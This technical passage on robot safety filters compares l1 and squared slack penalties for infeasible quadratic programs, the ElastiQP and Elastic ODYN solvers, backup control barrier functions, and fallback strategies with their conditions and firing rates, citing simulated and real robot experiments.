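The slack is the amount by which the action may violate the constraint, and wᵢ is the penalty per unit of violation. Because the penalty is proportional to the violation, it is called an *l1 penalty*. Each safety constraint needs a slack variable, but fixed actuator ranges can stay hard constraints because they never conflict with one another.

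As with the conversion to a box-constrained QP, an l1 penalty returns the original solution, if one exists, as long as every multiplier is below its wᵢ. Each unit of violation adds wᵢ to the objective, and the multiplier measures how much the rest of the objective would fall, so violating the constraint would raise the total.

For one active constraint without actuator limits, the multiplier is

(aᵀv − b)/‖a‖².

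The multiplier grows with the size of the proposal, and very fast as the row a gets shorter. If the proposal violates the constraint by 0.2 and the row has length 0.01, the multiplier is 2,000. Morton and colleagues suggest w = 1,000 as a default for robots, because the multipliers in their robot problems were often no larger than 1. On a set of general optimization problems, 1,000 would have been enough for only half of the problems. A safety filter has to handle policies that malfunction, so its designer should derive w from the largest proposal and the shortest row instead of relying on a default.

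A squared penalty, ½ρt², permits some violation even when the problem is feasible. In the wall example, the violation at h = 0.1 m is 0.8/(1 + ρ) m/s, which is above zero for any finite ρ. With ρ = 1,000, the violation is 0.0008 m/s and the robot ends up 0.5 mm past the wall, as it would with OSQP's default tolerance.

The two penalties also resolve conflicts differently. Suppose a cart approaches the robot from behind, so that the robot must drive at 0.5 m/s or more to avoid it, while the wall ahead still limits its speed to 0.2 m/s. With large weights the results are:

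| Penalty | Weights | Speed | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | wall higher | 0.2 m/s | cart constraint, by 0.3 m/s |
| l1 | cart higher | 0.5 m/s | wall constraint, by 0.3 m/s |
| l1 | equal | 0.5 m/s | wall constraint, by 0.3 m/s |
| squared | equal | 0.35 m/s | both, by 0.15 m/s |

With equal l1 weights, every speed between 0.2 and 0.5 m/s incurs the same total penalty, so the policy's proposal of 1 m/s determines which constraint the robot violates. To prevent this, a designer has to rank the constraints. The ranking can still fail when there are many constraints, because their weights add up. For example, two constraints with weights of 600 each that push in the same direction override one with a weight of 1,000.

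A relaxed problem always gives the controller an action, but an action with a positive slack is no longer certified. The controller should therefore read the slacks after every solve and treat a positive one as an alarm.

### ElastiQP

Adding a slack variable for each constraint would enlarge a filter with four unknowns and 312 constraints to 316 unknowns and 624 constraints. ElastiQP, the solver of Morton and colleagues, avoids this by working with the multipliers. With an l1 penalty, each multiplier has to stay between 0 and wᵢ, so the solver can remove the slacks and add only an upper limit on each multiplier to the dual active-set method described earlier. When a multiplier reaches wᵢ, the solver fixes it there and lets the action violate that constraint. If the constraint later holds by a margin, the solver puts it back into the working set.

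Morton and colleagues tested ElastiQP on recorded problems from three simulated robots, the largest a humanoid with 28 joints. They made problems infeasible by tightening one constraint until it conflicted with the others. On feasible humanoid problems, warm-started ElastiQP took 0.045 ms on average, compared with 0.043 ms for DAQP, the dual active-set solver it builds on. The next table shows the infeasible humanoid problems.

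| | ElastiQP | DAQP, soft mode | ProxQP, closest-feasible mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | l1 | squared | squared |
| Constraints violated | 1 | 28 | 29 |
| Total violation | 2.51 | 147 | 3.10 |
| Largest error in the equality constraints | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.2 |
| Average time, cold start | 0.178 ms | 0.104 ms | 36.5 ms |

ElastiQP violated only the constraint that had to be relaxed. Morton and colleagues report that it was up to 40 times faster than the best alternative with the same l1 penalty. DAQP's soft mode was about as fast as ElastiQP but spread the violation over 28 constraints.

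The test replayed precomputed problems, so ElastiQP's answers never affected a robot's motion. It shows how the solver distributes violations, but not whether a robot following its actions would stay safe. The published times are averages rather than worst cases. "Always-feasible" in the paper's title refers to the relaxed problem and doesn't protect against a timeout. ElastiQP is still a dual method, so if a solve is cut short, the resulting action may violate constraints that were never in conflict.

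### Elastic ODYN

Papatheodorou and colleagues chose the squared penalty for their solver because it keeps the problem smooth and so easier to differentiate. This matters when a network learns the constraints, because early in training it may produce contradictory ones, and a layer like OptNet then has no solution to differentiate.

In one experiment, the layer had to estimate a four-legged robot's mass, centre of mass, friction coefficient and force limit from 36 sets of foot forces. With the initial guesses, no forces within the contact limits could balance the robot in any of the 36 poses. The researchers therefore relaxed the balance equations but kept the contact limits as hard constraints. The layer learned the parameters slightly more accurately than QPLayer, the only other layer they found that can handle infeasible problems. In a separate test of about 800 gradients, the average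 error was below four parts per million in every group of problems.

Relaxing the constraints also reduces failed solves. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solver failed on 15.5% of a standard set of difficult feasible problems with hard constraints and 3.9% with relaxed ones. At 10⁻⁹, the failure rates were nearly the same, 16.5% and 15.5%.

A squared penalty can produce compromises that are poor for safety. When a humanoid robot had two contradictory targets, it settled halfway between them unless the researchers made one target a hard constraint. In a walking task, the relaxed solver found a usable trajectory where the version with hard constraints stalled, but the robot's feet sank slightly into the ground. All of these experiments were simulations.

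### Keeping the problem feasible with a backup manoeuvre

Yun and colleagues use a backup policy to keep their quadrotor's QP feasible. The general method is called *backup control barrier functions*. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) defines the protected set as every state from which the backup controller reaches a small, known safe region (the backup set) within a fixed time without violating a constraint. From a protected state, the backup action leads only to other protected states, so a safe action always exists.

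Take the robot that can brake at only 1 m/s², at distance h from the wall and speed s. Its backup manoeuvre is to brake fully until it stands still. It then stops h − s²/2 from the wall, so it is protected as long as h ≥ s²/2. After τ seconds of braking, its predicted distance is

d(τ) = h − sτ + ½τ².

The layer limits how fast each of these predicted distances may fall, just as an ordinary barrier constraint limits the fall of h.

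Whether the backup action satisfies all these constraints depends on α, and the theorem guarantees only that a suitable α exists. Suppose the robot is 8 cm from the wall at 0.4 m/s, so full braking stops it exactly at the wall. After 0.3 s of braking, its predicted distance is 5 mm and its predicted speed is 10 cm/s. With α(d) = 2d, the distance is allowed to fall at no more than 1 cm/s at that point, but it falls at 10 cm/s even under full braking. The QP is therefore infeasible, although the robot can still stop in time. With α(d) = √(2d), the limit at 5 mm is exactly 10 cm/s, and full braking satisfies the constraint at every point on the path.

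Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, remove this dependence on α. They limit only the change that comes from departing from the backup action. If the robot's acceleration is a, its departure from full braking is a + 1, and the constraint becomes

(a + 1)τ ≤ α(d(τ)).

Full braking makes the left side zero, so it satisfies the constraint for any α. It is also safe from any protected state, because full braking doesn't change where the robot will stop. At 10 cm from the wall and 0.4 m/s, α(d) = 2d requires braking at 0.9 m/s² or more.

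If d(τ) is negative, the method replaces it with zero on the right side, so the problem stays feasible even when the robot is too close to stop. Full braking is then the only permitted action, and the robot still hits the wall. So a feasible problem is proof of safety only when the machine started in the protected set.

Van Wijk and colleagues also give a method that needs no solver. It mixes the nominal and backup actions, using the smallest share μ of the backup action that satisfies every constraint. Each constraint takes the form p + qμ ≥ 0, so μ is the largest value of −p/q among the constraints with positive q, or zero if that value is negative. With suitable α, μ = 1 always satisfies them all. For example, if the machine is 10 cm from the wall and the policy's nominal action would keep it moving at 0.4 m/s, the constraint above gives μ = 0.9.

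This filter can't have a failed solve, but it still has to simulate the backup manoeuvre in every period. For a model aircraft with eight state variables, that takes 24 differential equations, compared with 72 for the usual QP. In simulation, the aircraft stayed inside its permitted airspace. But the filter's output is always a mixture of two actions, so with several actuators it may interfere more than the QP would.

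The protected set can also be too small for the task. Uzun and Daş simulated a quadrotor that had to descend from 11 m to 0 m through a narrow slot, with a backup controller that returned it to a hover at 12 m. With a 5 s prediction, the standard filter stopped the descent at 8.64 m because the backup controller could not bring the quadrotor back in time from any lower point. With a 7.5 s prediction it stopped at 5.04 m, and with 10 s it reached the goal.

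Lengthening the prediction from 5 s to 10 s roughly doubled the median time for simulating the backup manoeuvre, from 1.2 to 2.5 ms. Uzun and Daş instead store regions from which the quadrotor is already known to return safely, and let a prediction end in any of them. With their filter, the quadrotor reached the goal using a 5 s prediction and at most 0.5 ms of extra computation per step.

### The fallbacks and their conditions

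An optimization layer needs a separate fallback if its constraints don't include a backup manoeuvre, or if its solver can fail or run late. Each of the usual fallbacks is safe only under certain conditions.

| Fallback | Condition for safety |
|---|---|
| Hold the last action | it stays safe until the next certified action arrives |
| Follow the shifted plan | the old plan was feasible, the model is right and no obstacle has moved into the way |
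| Switch to a backup controller | the machine is in that controller's protected set |
| Brake or damp the joints | there is room to stop, and the machine is safe once it has stopped |
| Revert to the unfiltered policy | the policy's own action happens to be safe |
| Call a human | the machine stays safe while it waits |

Holding the last action needs no computation, but it is safe only briefly, for half a second in the wall example. The shifted plan lasts longer, and a known controller can take over when it ends.

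Braking suits a wheeled robot, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. The backup controller of van Wijk and colleagues puts the aircraft into a level turn, and its backup set consists of circles that stay clear of the boundary. *Damping* a walking robot means applying a torque against the motion of each joint. This slows the joints, but the robot may fall over.

Reverting to the policy removes the layer's protection when the machine is most likely to need it. In the wall example, the policy always proposes 1 m/s, so this fallback is safe only at half a metre or more from the wall, where the filter wouldn't have intervened. The fallback is especially risky for a policy trained with the layer in place, like the quadrotor policy of Yun and colleagues.

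A human operator can resolve situations that the controller can't, but not within a control period. If the operator takes five seconds to respond, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels five metres in that time, so the robot should stop before it requests help.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that chooses among 8 or 16 candidate action sequences and has several fallbacks for when a fixed safety check rejects them all. The robot first carries out a braking manoeuvre that the designers have verified in advance for every state in its operating range. If braking is not enough, it backs up to the last state in which a candidate passed the check, then searches again with more candidates, and finally asks for a human operator. Backing up needs its own check because something may have moved in behind the robot.

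### Why the fallback must be ready before the deadline

If the controller starts to compute a fallback only after the solver has timed out, the fallback will be late as well. It is safer to put the fallback into the output buffer at the start of each period and overwrite it only with an action that has passed the check. The actuators then receive the fallback even if the solver crashes. Computing the fallback first leaves the solver less time in each period. Filters with a backup manoeuvre need no extra time, because they have to calculate the backup action anyway to build the constraints.

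A longer manoeuvre may take more than one period to compute. The robot-arm controller in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* can use its old plan to gain that time:

1. When no new plan is available, the arm continues with the old one.
2. A second processor computes a stopping manoeuvre that begins at a later state of the old plan, from which the arm should still be able to stop.
3. If the main solver finds an acceptable plan in the meantime, the arm returns to normal operation.
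4. Otherwise the arm follows the stopping manoeuvre when it reaches that state.

The proof that this is safe assumes that the stopping manoeuvre has been computed before the arm reaches the state where it begins. The simulations used a single Newton step to fit the computation into one 5 ms period on the main processor. It took 1.71 ms on average and missed the deadline in one of 423 cases. Starting the computation a few periods earlier would allow for such a delay.

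### A robot arm that keeps its old plan

For its ordinary plans, the arm's controller uses the accept-or-reject check described earlier and keeps the previous plan if the new one breaks a state limit or hits an obstacle. If the new plan demands too much torque, the controller clips the torque and recalculates the resulting motion instead of rejecting the plan.

A robot arm can fall back on its old plan when the new problem is infeasible. A valid plan must pass through a learned safe set of states from which the arm can still stop. Because this set is only approximate, the arm may be unable to extend its plan and return to the set in time. The rest of the old plan still respects the limits, so the arm can follow it to its last safe state and then stop.

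A neural network estimates the highest joint speed from which the arm can stop, and the learned constraint requires the planned speed to be below that estimate by a chosen margin. The researchers do not check this constraint when they accept a plan, because a single Newton step often leaves the speed slightly above this limit. When they required plans to satisfy the constraint exactly, the arm made many unnecessary emergency stops.

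The choice is reasonable in practice, because a plan that enters the margin may still leave the arm able to stop. But the safety proof requires the state to be in the safe set, so it doesn't cover a plan that misses the constraint. In 400 simulated reaching tasks, the best version of the controller failed, by hitting an obstacle or a joint limit, less than 2% of the time with margins above 30%. The results don't show how many of these failures came from the unchecked constraint and how many from errors in the network. Accepting small violations up to a stated tolerance, and adding that tolerance to the margin, would avoid many needless stops while still limiting the violation.

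The controller also ran on a real six-joint arm with a 10 ms period. The solver alone finished within 8.29 ms in 99% of periods, but with the checks and the rest of the Python program included, only 92% of periods met the deadline. The recorded experiment had no constraint violations. However, because of the arm's high friction, the controller planned from its own predictions instead of the measured state. The old plan therefore always matched the state the controller planned from, which made it a more dependable fallback than it would be with real feedback.

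### A humanoid on uneven ground

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou et al., 2026) compares two fallbacks. Its filter limits the joint positions, speeds and torques of the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, and prevents the robot's limbs from colliding with each other. The filter runs every 2.5 ms and takes about 0.35 ms on average to compute, so infeasibility is a greater concern than missing the deadline.

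Each controller made 200 simulated walks on uneven ground, starting from the same set of initial conditions. A walk ended when the robot fell, exceeded a joint or speed limit, or collided with itself, or after 60 seconds. The QP became infeasible only on this terrain, at a rate of about 5% when it minimized the change in torque and about 11% when it minimized the change in acceleration. The robot then either damped its joints or reverted to the policy with its torques clipped to their limits, until the QP was feasible again.

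The choice of fallback made no significant difference to how long the robot survived. Median survival was 10 to 11 seconds for every controller. Reverting to the policy did marginally better, and only robots with this fallback reached 60 seconds. The confidence intervals for the differences lay within two seconds either way, which the researchers consider too small to matter, though it is about a fifth of the median survival time.

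These results are weak evidence about which fallback is safer, because the paper doesn't specify whether the infeasibility rates count walks or control periods. If they count walks, only about 10 or 22 of each controller's 200 walks used a fallback, so even a large difference between the fallbacks would barely affect the median. If they count periods, a rate of 5% means 20 infeasible problems per second, and the comparison is much more informative.

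Survival time also gives the same score to a robot that falls after ten seconds and one that exceeds a joint limit after ten seconds, although the damage may be very different. With the policy alone, 79% of walks ended in a joint violation. Adding the QP filter made these violations much less common, and 42 to 53% of walks ended in a fall. The filter has no balance constraint, so it could not have prevented a fall even if every QP had been feasible.

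Muraccioli and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantee lapses when the QP is infeasible. They suggest slack variables, or a program that gives joint-position and collision constraints priority over torque and speed limits. For this robot, relaxing the speed limits before the collision constraints seems a better first response than either fallback, because it preserves the most important protection. Torque limits are harder to relax, since a motor can't exceed its physical limit.

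### How often can a fallback fire?

A robot that never moves doesn't hit anything. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that developers should report how often the fallback fires alongside the collision rate. The acceptable frequency depends mainly on how much time each fallback costs. If it fires in a fraction p of normal periods of length T, and each time stops the machine for D seconds, the share of time lost is about

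D / (D + T/p).

If the control period is 10 ms and the fallback fires in one period in 10,000, it fires about once every 100 seconds of operation. A robot that needs 5 seconds to stop and restart then loses about 5% of its time. If it has to wait 5 minutes for a human, it loses 75%. To keep the loss below 1%, the fallback can fire in at most one period in 50,000 with the 5-second restart, and one in 3 million with the 5-minute wait.

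Following the shifted plan for one period has almost no downside, so a controller can do it often as long as a new plan arrives before the shifted one runs out. A designer can therefore have the controller follow the shifted plan during short interruptions, brake if they continue, and call a human only if the robot can't restart. The stopping manoeuvre in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* also allows a restart, and the arm sometimes completed its task afterwards.

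Larger safety margins made the arm stop more often, and its cost rose from about 15% to 18% above the optimum. A simpler controller that required every plan to end at a standstill never failed in these tests, but its cost was always more than 30% above the optimum. The simpler controller may still be the better choice when a collision would be serious.

The average rate of fallbacks can hide long interruptions. A solver that misses one deadline may recover in the next period, but an infeasible problem usually persists until the machine or the obstacle moves. If standing still doesn't resolve the conflict, the robot may stop, restart and stop again in the same place. Engineers should measure the longest run of consecutive fallbacks as well as the rate. They should also record the cause of each fallback, because frequent timeouts require a faster solver or a longer period, while frequent infeasibility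 requires a change to the constraints, the backup manoeuvre or the policy.
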